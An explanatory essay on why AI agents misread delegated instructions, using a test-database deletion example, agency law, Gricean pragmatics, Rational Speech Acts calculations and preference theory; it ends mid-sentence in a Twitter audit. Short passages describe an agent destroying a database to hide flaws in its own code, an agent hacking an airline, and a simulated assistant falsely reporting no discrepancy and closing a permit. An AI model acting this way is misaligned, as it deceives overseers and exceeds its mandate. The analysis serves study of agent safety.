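# How AI agents misread explicit instructions, and why harm can follow without hidden desires

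## Delegation, instructions and intended goals

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or buying things. People delegate work to it in a sentence or two of ordinary language, and the agent works out the steps and performs them, often with nobody watching. The instructions rarely contain everything the person had in mind, so the agent has to infer the rest and can get it wrong. Serious damage can follow even when the request was sensible and the agent was trying to fulfil it.

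A *delegated agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions for a person or organisation, called the *principal*. An *instruction* is what the principal says or writes to tell the agent what to do. The *intended goal* is what the principal meant the instruction to achieve, including any unstated conditions. The *scope* consists of the objects and kinds of action that the principal has authorised. A *misreading* occurs when the agent acts on an interpretation that differs from the intended goal.

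The terms "principal" and "agent" come from the law that governs one person acting for another. DeMott (2015) explains in *Defining agency and its scope* that American courts find an agency relationship where one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under that person's control, and owes that person loyalty in doing so. Some other fiduciaries, such as trustees, decide what would be best for a beneficiary, but an agent acts as an extension of the principal and must interpret instructions as it reasonably understands the principal would wish at the time of acting. A human agent agrees to come under the principal's control, as *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out, but a program does not, so software fits this definition only by analogy. It still has to interpret the instructions it is given.

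AI developers have adopted this vocabulary. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, "principals" are those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. They are of three types: Anthropic itself, the businesses and developers who build products on the model, and the users of those products. A developer who builds an app and then uses it fills two of these roles.

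### From a sentence to a command

A language model generates text and cannot delete a file by itself. It becomes an agent through a *harness*, which *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) describes as the ordinary code around a model that controls when the model is used and what access it has to tools. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that coding agents follow. The model proposes a command, a file edit or a call to another program. The harness carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to propose the next action. The cycle repeats until the turn is complete.

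*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes the agent's authorisation as a "mandate", a record of the goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and constraints that the principal has set. The agent has to translate this mandate into its own intentions, which is one of the first points where delegation can fail. The agent may understand the mandate differently from how the principal meant it, and the difference then affects its later behaviour. The principal cannot look inside the agent to check, and sees only the record of what it did.

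A one-sentence request can lead an agent to take many steps. Schneier and Raghavan recount how the AI researcher Simon Willison asked an agent running on Anthropic's Fable model to track down a stray scroll bar in a web application. While he was away, the agent opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tools, built a page to reproduce the fault and started a local web server to take measurements, and it found the bug. Willison had asked for none of these steps, and each involved a decision about what his request allowed.

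Most harnesses can either ask for approval before an action or proceed without it. Approval is a weaker check than it looks because people tire of it. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its Claude Code agent approve 93% of permission prompts. With confirmation switched off, only the agent's own judgement can prevent an instruction from leading to an irreversible action.

### The owner and her test databases

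A company owner tells her agent, "Delete the old test databases." The agent finds three candidates.

- test-2024 is disused.
- test-main is years old, but the company uses it every night.
- archive-old holds customer records, and somebody filed it among the tests by mistake.

She means only test-2024.

Her words also fit the other two databases. "Old" could describe test-main by its age or archive-old by its name. "Test" could also describe archive-old if the agent goes by where the database is filed. She may have written "databases" because she did not remember how many there were, but an agent that takes the plural literally will look for at least two.

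An agent can cause harm through a series of ordinary steps. It lists the databases filed under tests, finds three, and sees from their creation dates that none is recent. It deletes all three, the server confirms each deletion, and the agent reports that the old test databases are gone. The report is true under the agent's interpretation. The owner may discover the problem only when the nightly work fails or a customer asks for a record.

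Ji and colleagues call an instruction *underspecified* when it leaves out something the agent must know to be sure of acting correctly: which operation to perform, on what object, or how far to go. Their examples include "the old one" and "the stale config", which match several candidates and leave the agent to confirm or guess. The owner made the operation clear but not the object. How much remains open also depends on what else the agent can see. A log of recent connections would rule out test-main, and a look at the contents would rule out archive-old. Developers expect agents to resolve some of this ambiguity themselves. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an account of the company's rules for its models, an agent should fill in the details of underspecified instructions while carefully controlling its side effects.

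The owner could have written a better instruction by naming test-2024, but the name would not have supplied every condition. Suppose that she gives the order on Monday, her engineers start using test-2024 again on Wednesday, and the agent reaches the order on Friday. She would no longer want the deletion, and she could hardly have listed every such event in advance. Schneier and Raghavan illustrate the general point with a dialogue from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. One speaker asks whether there is water in the refrigerator, and the other says yes. When asked where, the second speaker answers that it is in the cells of the eggplant. People manage despite such gaps because they share a lot of context, so a friend who goes to get coffee knows not to bring back a sack of raw beans or snatch a stranger's cup.

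Anthropic's document helps to specify the intended goal by breaking down what a principal wants. *Immediate desires* are the outcomes the person asks for, read neither too literally nor too liberally. *Final goals* are the motives behind the request. *Background desiderata* are standards a response should meet even if the person never thinks to mention them, such as staying in the programming language already in use. The owner's immediate desire is to have test-2024 deleted. Her final goal might be a smaller storage bill. Her background desiderata include her assumptions that nightly work will continue and that customer records will survive. An agent that knew about the storage bill would still not be authorized to delete archive-old, however much space that saved. Anthropic gives a similar example, in which a model that notices other bugs while fixing one should point them out but not necessarily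 fix them.

Scope also differs from technical permission. The owner's credentials may open all three databases, and the server may accept all three commands. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a proposal about software that acts through a person's online accounts, limits the agent to actions within both the account's existing privileges and the user's authorisation. The credentials satisfy only the first condition.

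Agency law has a test for what an instruction authorises. Open Casebook's *Agency* reproduces the relevant section of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American agency law. An agent has authority for acts that the principal designates or implies, and for acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. A driver whose employer sends him across the country with a package may buy petrol at the employer's expense, but not a games console. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the standard is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would interpret the words in context, including any circumstances of which the agent has notice. Under this standard, an AI agent whose owner mentioned last week that test-main runs every night cannot use the dictionary definition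 of "old" to justify treating test-main as old.

This test measures whether an interpretation is reasonable, and a reasonable interpretation can still be a misreading. If nothing the agent could access showed what archive-old contained, a careful employee might have deleted it too, and the owner would still have lost her customer records. Whether the agent was at fault depends on what it could have known, but it misread her if she meant something else.

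An agent can produce the same result without misreading its instructions. The October edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) distinguishes misunderstanding a task from being misled by a third party, such as through malicious instructions planted in a website, and from execution errors, where the assistant understands the task but makes a mistake carrying it out. An agent told to delete what is "old" has misread the instruction if it decides that this includes test-main, but has made an execution error if it correctly chooses test-2024 and then sends the delete command to the wrong server.

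### Two senses of "hidden desires"

When an agent does something harmful, people may think that somebody must have wanted it at some level. The principal might have a hidden desire. For example, an owner might half-wish the customer archive gone because it is full of complaints about her, but be ashamed to act on the wish. An agent that deletes the archive to please her serves an unendorsed preference. Alternatively, the AI system might have a hidden goal. For example, an agent might wipe test-main because the nightly tests would expose faults in its own code.

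An agent can misread a request even when the owner knows exactly what she wants and approves of it on reflection, and the agent has no aim except to carry it out. The commands and the loss are the same in all three cases, so it is hard to infer the cause from the damage, but the cause matters for prevention. If the owner had added "keep anything still in use", a compliant agent would have had a reason to check test-main before deleting it. The same words would offer little protection against an agent with its own reason to destroy the database.

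### Wish stories and Wiener's warning

People have long told stories about this problem. King Midas asked the god Dionysus to make everything he touched turn to gold, and his bread, his wine and his daughter did. Schneier and Raghavan's *AIs as Modern Genies*, an essay of September 2026, treats the story as one about language as well as greed. The gods gave Midas what he asked for, but he could not spell out every restriction on his wish beforehand. The sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to carry water and cannot stop it when the house floods. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man uses a talisman to wish for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from his son's factory reports that the machinery has killed the young man and that the company is sending £200 in consolation.

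The mathematician Norbert Wiener brought two of these tales into the discussion of computers in his *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He described an existing checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could defeat its own programmer with tactics he had not foreseen. Wiener inferred that people might not understand what a machine was doing until long after it had finished. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a military machine trained on a war game whose rules for victory did not match what the country wanted. Such a machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

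Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". On this account, the danger arises when people communicate the purpose incompletely and the machine acts too quickly or too irreversibly for them to correct it. Knowing the stopping charm would have let the apprentice limit the damage to a wet floor. The owner's databases are exposed to this danger because deletion takes seconds and may be irreversible if there is no backup.

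Wiener's factory is only partly comparable to present-day agents. It has a stated objective, a quantity to be increased, and no way of asking what the quantity was for. A language model receives a sentence, and its training text is full of evidence about what people mean by such sentences. Schneier and Raghavan, however, hold that AI cannot yet grasp the unstated context of a request. According to AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, some people think this kind of failure is less likely because language models appear to understand human intent, but the question is actively debated.

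In their July essay, Schneier and Raghavan proposed a "Genie coefficient" to measure the gap between what a user asked an AI system to do and what it did, judged by what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. They distinguish a "Dionysus" genie, which takes the words literally and produces something the user never intended, from a "golem" genie, which achieves the right result but causes harm along the way. An agent that books the right flight by hacking the airline is a golem. Both can count as misreadings, since an intended goal includes unstated conditions.

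The stories mislead when they include a villain. Wiener introduces his examples as tales in which magic is literal-minded, yet in one of them, from the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman releases a genie that has sworn to destroy him. He has made no wish for the genie to misread, so the story belongs with cases of hidden goals. The monkey's paw is harder to place, because the money arrives as requested and Wiener's retelling doesn't make clear whether the talisman is spiteful or careless. Schneier and Raghavan stipulate that in genie behaviour the AI "is trying to comply", but they close by urging people to measure how often these systems "betray us". That phrase implies disloyalty, which doesn't describe an agent that deletes test-main because it took "old" to mean "created long ago".

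AISafety.info advises treating such fiction as illustration rather than argument, and the database case gives a practical reason to agree. Midas gets one wish, which Dionysus grants without asking about it, whereas the owner's agent can read the connection log, look inside archive-old, or send her a one-line question before it deletes anything.

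## How an agent can misread an instruction

The owner's instruction, "Delete the old test databases", does not settle which databases she wants deleted. Someone who meant only test-2024 could naturally write it, and so could someone who meant both test-2024 and test-main. Her agent therefore needs to check the connection log, look inside archive-old or ask her. Philosophers of language studied this gap between what a sentence means and what its speaker means long before anyone gave instructions to software, and their work describes much of what a hearer has to supply.

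### What the words leave out

*Literal meaning* (Searle, 1978) argues that, in general, a sentence has a literal meaning only relative to a set of background assumptions. This challenges the widely held view that every sentence has a literal meaning that stays the same in any context. Searle's claim applies to plain speech as well as hints and metaphors. A diner who orders steak with fried potatoes is speaking literally, yet the restaurant has not filled the order if it delivers the steak to his house encased in concrete. The diner did not rule out concrete because it never occurred to him that he had to. Searle also uses the verb "cut", which is not ambiguous even though people do different things when they cut grass and when they cut cake. Someone who was asked to cut a cake and ran a mower over it would not have carried out the request.

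"Delete" is similarly ambiguous. Deleting a document on a laptop often moves it to a bin, from which anyone can restore it, while deleting a database on a server usually destroys it. The agent also can't tell from the word alone whether to remove backup copies or user accounts. The owner could add a phrase about backups, but she would then be relying on further assumptions about what counts as a backup.

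Other philosophers reject Searle's conclusion and hold that sentences have a meaning independent of the social settings where they are used. The agent's difficulty is much the same on either view, because if "old test databases" has a context-free meaning, it covers both test-2024 and test-main.

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained how hearers get further than this. He separated what a speaker says from what the speaker *implicates*, or conveys without saying. A motorist says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. She hasn't said that the garage is open, but her answer would be irrelevant if she thought it was closed, so the motorist can conclude that she thinks it is or may be open.

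The motorist's inference depends on what Grice calls the Cooperative Principle, the assumption that people contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires. He divides it into four groups of maxims: give as much information as the purpose needs and no more (Quantity), avoid falsehoods and unsupported claims (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear (Manner). He wrote the maxims for exchanges of information and noted that they needed extending to cover directing other people's actions. He already drew parallels with practical help, such as that if somebody mending a car needs four screws, the helper should hand over four, rather than two or six.

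A Gricean agent can infer from the word "old" that the owner probably means to spare at least one test database. If she wanted them all gone, "Delete the test databases" would have been enough. But the inference is defeasible, because she could cancel it by adding "in fact, delete them all", and she might have written "old" only because she thinks of all her test databases as old.

Grice also lists what a hearer needs to work out an implicature: the conventional meaning of the words and what they refer to, the Cooperative Principle, the context, background knowledge, and the fact that both parties have all of this and know or assume that they do. This last condition is especially likely to fail when a person delegates to software. The owner knows that test-main runs every night and may assume her agent knows too. If the agent has never seen the schedule, she has left out a fact she believes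 they share, and the agent has no sign that anything is missing.

A hearer with all the right information may still not arrive at a single interpretation. Grice points out that several explanations can make sense of a remark, and that when the list of possible explanations is open, what the speaker implied is equally indeterminate. People can tolerate this in conversation, but an agent about to delete something has to choose a command.

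### Ambiguity, missing information and bad orders

An instruction is *ambiguous* when it has several reasonable readings. For example, "old" could mean "disused" or "created long ago". Information is *missing* when no reading of the instruction supplies it. In this case, the owner did not specify whether to make a backup before deleting.

*AM-Bench* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents that receive incomplete instructions, applies this distinction to the goal, the context (such as which files or systems to use) and the constraints. The result is six ways of leaving a task incomplete. On the owner's server they could take these forms:

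| | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Tidy up the test databases" could mean deleting, archiving or renaming them | "Do something about the test databases" names no result |
| Context | "Delete the old test databases" fits more than one database | "Delete test-2024" names no server, and two servers each have a database of that name |
| Constraint | "Do it when things are quiet" could mean at night, when the staff are away but test-main is busy | Nobody has mentioned that the nightly work must continue |

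An agent can sometimes resolve an ambiguity by reading the instruction and the conversation more closely. If information is missing, the agent has to get it from somewhere else, such as a log, a company policy or the owner.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) instead treats ambiguity as a property of the language and underspecification as a property of the request and its context together. The word "old" has two senses on any server. But on a server with one test database, both senses lead to the same deletion, so the owner's sentence isn't underspecified there. Nobody can therefore tell from the text of an instruction alone whether it is underspecified.

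A clear instruction can still be a mistake. Suppose the owner writes "Delete archive-old", knowing that it holds customer records, because she has decided that the company can do without them. The agent deletes it, and a month later a tax inspector asks for the records. The agent understood her correctly, and a better interpreter would also have deleted the archive. The mistake was her decision, though a warning might have helped.

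Suppose instead that she had forgotten what archive-old contained and assumed that customer records would survive. Keeping those records was then part of her intended goal, so the deletion violated that goal even though she had named the database herself. The order has the same wording in both cases, but the bad decision differs from the misreading in what she knew and accepted when she gave the order, and the agent may have no evidence of that.

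### The kinds of misreading

Because of these gaps, an agent can misinterpret an instruction in several ways, and a single deletion can involve more than one of these errors.

An agent *reads too literally* when it treats anything the words allow as permitted. The plainest case is deleting test-main because its creation date makes it "old". Someone who took the passer-by's remark about the garage this literally would learn where the garage is but stay by the car. Literal reading can also make an agent do too little. Suppose the owner wants to free storage, most of which is taken up by automatic copies of test-2024. An agent that deletes the database but keeps the copies, because a copy is not a "database", follows her words but frees very little storage.

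*Choosing the wrong object* means doing what the principal asked to something she did not have in mind, as when an agent relies on how things are filed and deletes archive-old. *Doing too much to the right object* means correctly choosing test-2024 but also removing its backups, its user accounts and the server it ran on. Ji and colleagues scored these errors separately in coding agents, as "Wrong Target" and "OverScope", and found that unclear targets were the main source of wrong-target errors. How much the agent should remove depends on the purpose of the request. Deleting the backups is necessary if the owner wants to free the space they use, but disastrous if she was relying on them in case she needed to restore the data.

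An agent may also pick the wrong operation. In an example from She and colleagues, a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent calls a tool that sends Daniel the money. They class this as a tool-level failure because nothing in the request supports using that tool. The action alone does not show whether the agent misread the request. It may have misread "request $30" as an instruction to settle a debt, or it may have understood the request and called the wrong function, which would be an execution error.

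An agent *ignores an unstated constraint* when it violates a condition that the principal took for granted. The owner never said that the nightly work must continue, or that nobody should delete data in the middle of an audit. An agent that removes test-main breaks the first condition, whatever led it to choose test-main. A sensible employee would recognise most such constraints when an action was about to break them.

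*Taking a question as permission to act* can be an innocent mistake, because English speakers often phrase requests as questions. "Can you delete test-2024?" is usually an order. Grice's reasoning explains why. The agent obviously can delete it, so asking would be pointless unless the owner wanted it done. But if she asks "Do we still need test-2024?", she may well not know the answer, and an agent that replies by deleting the database has treated her uncertainty as a decision. "Could we get rid of test-2024?" could be a request or a real question, and a hearer would have to judge from what came before it.

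*Following an instruction after circumstances have changed* is the error in the earlier case, where the agent carries out Monday's order on Friday. The nineteenth-century jurist Francis Lieber discussed a housekeeper who tells a servant to fetch some soupmeat. The order seems simple because the two share assumptions about shops, money and supper, and because those assumptions hold while the servant is on his errand. A software agent's assumptions can become false even during a very short task. The agent may list the databases, find test-2024 idle, and delete it two minutes later, after an engineer has connected.

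An agent may also learn of the change and carry on anyway. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong et al., 2026) describes a simulated assistant that handles building permits. A summary lists every inspection as complete, but the underlying records show that a fire-safety reinspection is still pending. The assistant opens the records. A simulated user keeps pressing it to rely on the summary, and it writes that it found no discrepancy and closes the permit. It had the correct information when it acted, so a wrong belief about the circumstances cannot fully explain its actions.

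The last kind, *over-inference*, is attributing to the principal a wish or permission that neither her words nor the circumstances support. An agent over-infers if it learns about the storage bill, decides that the owner wants to save money generally, and cancels two software subscriptions. In an example from She and colleagues, a user tells an agent to "handle" a payment request, which could mean paying it, rejecting it or just reporting it, and the agent pays overdue tickets automatically. Literal reading and over-inference come from opposite habits, but either can lead an agent to delete test-main, in the first case because the word "old" fits and in the second because the agent thinks the owner would like a clean server.

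She and her colleagues judge an action by whether the evidence justified it, so they count it as misaligned when the agent arbitrarily picks one of several open interpretations, even if the guess matches what the user had in mind. Under the definition of misreading used so far, an agent that correctly picks test-2024 by chance has not misread the owner, though the owner would be unwise to trust it again. A guardrail that must approve or block an action in advance can only check whether the action is justified, because it has no access to the user's true intention.

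Jia and colleagues classify failures in yet another way. One of their categories covers both misunderstanding the user's intent, constraints or priorities and giving in to pressure. Another covers both pursuing the wrong goal and ignoring harmful side effects. The loss of the nightly work could belong to either, depending on whether the agent failed to understand that the work mattered or disregarded it. Because these categories are so broad, their totals cannot show how often agents misread instructions.

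### A listener that reasons about the speaker

Some misreadings come from carelessness, but others would happen even if the agent were very careful. The *Rational Speech Acts* (RSA) model, a mathematical version of Grice's account, can be used to calculate when. It treats understanding as an inference about why a speaker chose one wording over another.

Suppose a speaker sees a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and uses one word, "blue", to pick one out. The word fits both the blue square and the blue circle, but a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only that object. "Blue" therefore more likely means the square. In *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) calculate a 60% probability that the speaker means the square.

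People reason in roughly this way. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, tested the model on 745 online participants. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. A second group bet on which object a speaker meant by an unfamiliar word, which measured their prior expectations. A third group heard a real word, such as "blue", and bet on the object. The prior expectations alone hardly predicted the third group's bets (a correlation of 0.19). Combined with the model of the speaker, they predicted those bets almost perfectly (0.99, or 0.87 without the cases where the model predicted 0 or 100). The test used only three objects and one-word messages, so it is better evidence for the form of the reasoning than for any forecast about real instructions.

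The model has three equations, in which *m* is a meaning and *u* is a wording. The term ⟦*u*⟧(*m*) is 1 if the wording fits the meaning and 0 if it does not. *P*(*m*) is the *prior*, the probability the listener gives the meaning before hearing anything. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so one scales the results to add up to 100%.

A *literal listener* discards the meanings that do not fit the words and keeps its prior over the rest:

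$$P_{\text{literal}}(m \mid u) \propto [\![u]\!](m)\,P(m)$$

A *speaker* prefers wordings that would lead the literal listener to the right meaning, minus a cost *C*(*u*) for wordings that take more effort:

$$P_{\text{speaker}}(u \mid m) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log P_{\text{literal}}(m \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

The number α, called rationality, sets how strictly the speaker keeps to the most effective wording. A *pragmatic listener* then works backwards from the wording to the meaning that would best explain it:

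$$P_{\text{pragmatic}}(m \mid u) \propto P_{\text{speaker}}(u \mid m)\,P(m)$$

If we leave archive-old aside, the owner can mean either "only the disused database" (meaning A) or "both test databases" (meaning B). She can write "old", which fits both meanings, or "all", which fits only B. If rationality is 1 and the cost of words is zero, the logarithm and the exponential cancel out, and the speaker uses each wording in proportion to the probability that the literal listener will infer the right meaning from it.

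| | Agent starts with 50% on each | Agent starts with 90% on B |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener hears "old" | A 50%, B 50% | A 10%, B 90% |
| Literal listener hears "all" | B 100% | B 100% |
| Owner who means A writes "old" | 100% | 100% |
| Owner who means B writes "old" | 33% | 47% |
| Pragmatic listener hears "old" | A 75%, B 25% | A 19%, B 81% |

An owner who means B can write "all", which always works, or "old", which works half the time, so she writes "all" twice as often and "old" only a third of the time. An owner who means A can only write "old", so she is three times as likely to write it. With equal priors, the probability that an owner who writes "old" means A is therefore 75%.

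Now suppose the agent starts out 90% confident that the owner means B, perhaps because most of the people it has worked for wanted their test servers emptied. An owner who means B would then have little reason to write "all", since the literal listener would already choose B nine times in ten on reading "old". She would write "old" in 0.9/1.9 of cases, or 47%. The pragmatic listener weighs 0.1 × 1 for A against 0.9 × 0.47 for B, which gives A a probability of 19%.

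The agent reasoned correctly but misread its principal because its beliefs about her were wrong. The word "old" raised the probability it assigned to A, the correct meaning, from 10% to 19%, but B remained likelier. In the terminology of Scontras and colleagues, "old" pragmatically conveys A, and the listener can draw that inference and still believe B. If the agent acts on B, it will delete test-main.

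How badly it misreads her depends on the literal listener's assumptions, which differ between versions of the model. The table follows Goodman and Frank's 2016 review, *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, where the literal listener shares the prior. In the original version, which Frank and Goodman's *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012) derives in full, the literal listener treats all fitting meanings as equally likely. A then ends at 25% instead of 19%, and the equal-prior result stays at 75%.

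The gap between the versions widens if the agent assumes that the owner chose her words very carefully. With rationality at 4 and 90% on B at the start, A reaches 65% in the original version but only 22% in the later one. In the later version, the agent imagines a speaker who knows which meaning the listener expects and relies on that. The real owner doesn't know that her agent expects people to want their servers emptied. An agent that reasons this way makes a second mistake about her by assuming that she shares its expectations, and as a result her words do less to correct the first mistake.

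It is also risky for an agent to assume that a speaker chose her words carefully. In Goodman and Frank's model, the listener assumes that speakers are rational. They note that this may be optimistic and cite evidence that real speakers are egocentric, make errors and work under time pressure. An owner typing between meetings may not have thought about whether to write "old" or "all". Learning more about this owner would help more than raising α. The agent can ask her, or it can treat her stated goal as evidence of her intended one, as a method called inverse reward design does.

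The result also depends on which other wordings the agent thinks she could have used. Suppose she could also have written "test-2024", which fits only A. An owner who means A would then have a better wording than "old", as an owner who means B already does. With equal priors, the probability of A drops from 75% to 50%, so "old" is no longer evidence for either meaning. But she could have written "test-2024" only if she remembered the name. In a similar example from Grice, somebody says that a friend lives "somewhere in the South of France", which implies that he does not know the town. A vague description of a database may likewise show that the owner has lost track of what is on her server. Goodman and Frank list where the alternatives come from as an open question for their theory.

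The analysis so far has treated her plural as harmless, but on a strict reading it rules out meaning A. *(RSA)^2* (2025) proves that a standard pragmatic listener gives zero probability to any meaning that the literal sense excludes. Such an agent would have to conclude that she wants both databases gone, whatever else it knew about her. *(RSA)^2* changes the model so that the listener also considers rhetorical strategies such as irony, but a loose plural is hardly one of these. A simpler fix is to let words fit meanings by degrees, which Scontras and colleagues note the equations allow. If a single database fits the plural to a degree of only 0.2, A still has a probability of 69% with equal priors, because an owner who means A has no better wording in the two-word model.

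Language models do not compute these equations when they read a request, so the percentages do not predict what any product will do. The equations describe a listener that reasons ideally but has limited knowledge and starts from a fixed list of meanings. When the instruction is ambiguous, the listener can weigh A against B. But if the owner wants test-2024 deleted only after somebody has saved a copy, and that meaning is not on the list, the listener can never arrive at it, however carefully it reasons about the word "old".

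## Unconscious and unendorsed preferences

An agent that knew the owner better would misread her less often, and one way it could get to know her is by watching what she does. But people sometimes do or want things they wish they didn't. An agent that learns from the owner's behaviour may correctly identify a wish of hers and still be wrong to act on it.

An *unendorsed preference* is one that the principal has but rejects on reflection. An *unconscious preference* influences her behaviour without her being aware of it. She may know that she resents a colleague and be ashamed of it, which makes the resentment conscious but unendorsed. She may also have an unconscious habit of opening short reports before long ones. She wouldn't mind if somebody pointed it out, and an agent that sends her short reports is helping her. The problem arises when an agent acts on a preference that she would reject,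 whether or not she knows that she has it.

### Desires about desires

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a way to describe this kind of inner conflict. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a person's *will* as the desire that produces action. A *second-order volition* is the wish for a particular desire to be one's will. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a set of teaching notes, recounts Frankfurt's example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts. She might want to feel their craving in order to understand it, which is a second-order desire, but she has no second-order volition for the craving because she doesn't want it to lead her to take drugs.

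Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug, wants that craving not to move him, and takes the drug anyway. Frankfurt contrasts him with a *wanton*, who has no second-order volitions and doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

In these terms, the owner's grudge is unendorsed if she wants not to act on it. She may have resisted it for years, paying the colleague on time and answering his messages politely. The addict takes the drug only after his craving overcomes his resistance, but an agent can act on the owner's grudge even though she has successfully resisted it.

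A second-order volition need not be a moral stance, so the owner could also endorse her grudge. An agent that harmed the colleague would then be serving a malicious wish that she stands by, without misreading her. People also have many desires they have never thought about. Anyone who says the owner "rejects on reflection" a wish she has never considered is predicting what she would say if she considered it, and the prediction can be wrong.

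### Six things an agent could follow

In 2020, the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished six things people might try to align an AI system with, and raised an objection to each. On the owner's server, the six lead to different actions.

| What the agent follows | What it does on the server | Gabriel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions: what she tells it to do | Deletes everything her words cover, including test-main | Excessive literalism gives people what they asked for instead of what they wanted |
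| Expressed intentions: what she means it to do | Deletes test-2024 | Her intention may be harmful, irrational or misinformed |
| Revealed preferences: what her behaviour shows she prefers | Deletes whatever her habits suggest she wants gone | People choose things that harm them, and some want to harm others |
| Informed preferences: what she would want if she were rational and informed | Deletes test-2024 unless some fact she lacks would change her mind | Rational, informed people can still have harmful aims |
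| Interests: what is objectively best for her | Keeps test-2024 if she would be better off with it | An act can be in her interest and still be wrong, as theft can be |
| Values: what it morally ought to do | Keeps any data to which other people have a right | Somebody must decide whose values count, and by what right |

Expressed intentions are close to what earlier sections called the intended goal. Revealed preferences include unendorsed ones, because behaviour includes what people do from habit, weakness or spite.

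Gabriel has further objections to revealed preferences. Many different goals fit the same behaviour, so an observer has to make contestable assumptions about how rational the person is. If the owner keeps opening her colleague's files late at night, she may be checking his work, worrying about it or looking for mistakes to use against him. Behaviour also provides little evidence of what people want in situations that rarely occur, such as emergencies. And people adapt their wishes to their circumstances, so somebody who has had few opportunities may come to want less than they deserve.

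Following informed preferences would correct only the errors that come from missing facts and bad reasoning. Gabriel cites Hume's view that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any end. The owner could know everything about her colleague, reason perfectly and still want him to fail. She needs an agent not to act on desires she disowns, and those desires can be well informed.

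### Learning wishes from behaviour

A system can serve unendorsed preferences even when its designers want only to make people happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host. A guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. The same inference might have been correct if the bowl had held salad.

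Their model divides a user into two selves. An impulsive self reacts to each post or video, and if the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next item without deciding to. Otherwise a forward-looking self decides whether to stay. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v̄* is the average value of an item to the forward-looking self, while that self is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in the time.
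- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the forward-looking self still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. The forward-looking self stays interested for an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items and gains *v̄* − *W* from each. After that it would like to leave, but the impulsive self may keep going for an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) further items, each of which costs *W* in lost time. Adding the phases gives

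$$\text{expected benefit} = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

$$\text{expected session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the expected benefit would be negative, the forward-looking self keeps the user off the platform altogether, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose that *W* is 1 and *v̄* is 1.5. The platform then tries out different content:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
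|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.92 | 0 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| More compulsive | 0.90 | 5/7 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Still more compulsive | 0.90 | 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| Slightly beyond that | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The platform sees how many items people view but not how much they benefit. When sessions lengthen from 10 items to 12.5, it can't tell whether users are a quarter better off or only half as well off as before. If it keeps making the content more compulsive because sessions keep getting longer, it reaches the point where users gain nothing, and one more step makes them quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in their model, when only *p* changes, the value of *p* that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with no benefit.

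Compulsive content can also be better. If the value of an item rises by half of *p*, the user in this example does best at a *p* of about 0.55, where her benefit is 6.5 instead of 5, so removing everything that appeals to impulse would also be a mistake. A platform that maximises session length will go past that point to a *p* of about 0.9, where her benefit is again zero.

This argument holds even without advertising or greed. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform whose only goal is its users' welfare, and they point out that a browser plug-in that re-ranked posts for a user would face the same difficulty if its only information were her activity. An agent that works only for its owner and earns nothing from her attention is in the same position as the plug-in.

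The model shows that the failure can occur, but not how often. The researchers also openly choose to treat the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's actual ones. Someone who thinks impulses deserve some weight would estimate a smaller loss.

### What two audits of Twitter found

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a real ranking system departs from what people say they want. In February 2023, Twitter ordered posts by predicting actions such as replying, reposting or lingering. The researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown them and hid the page while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that each person followed. Participants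 then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

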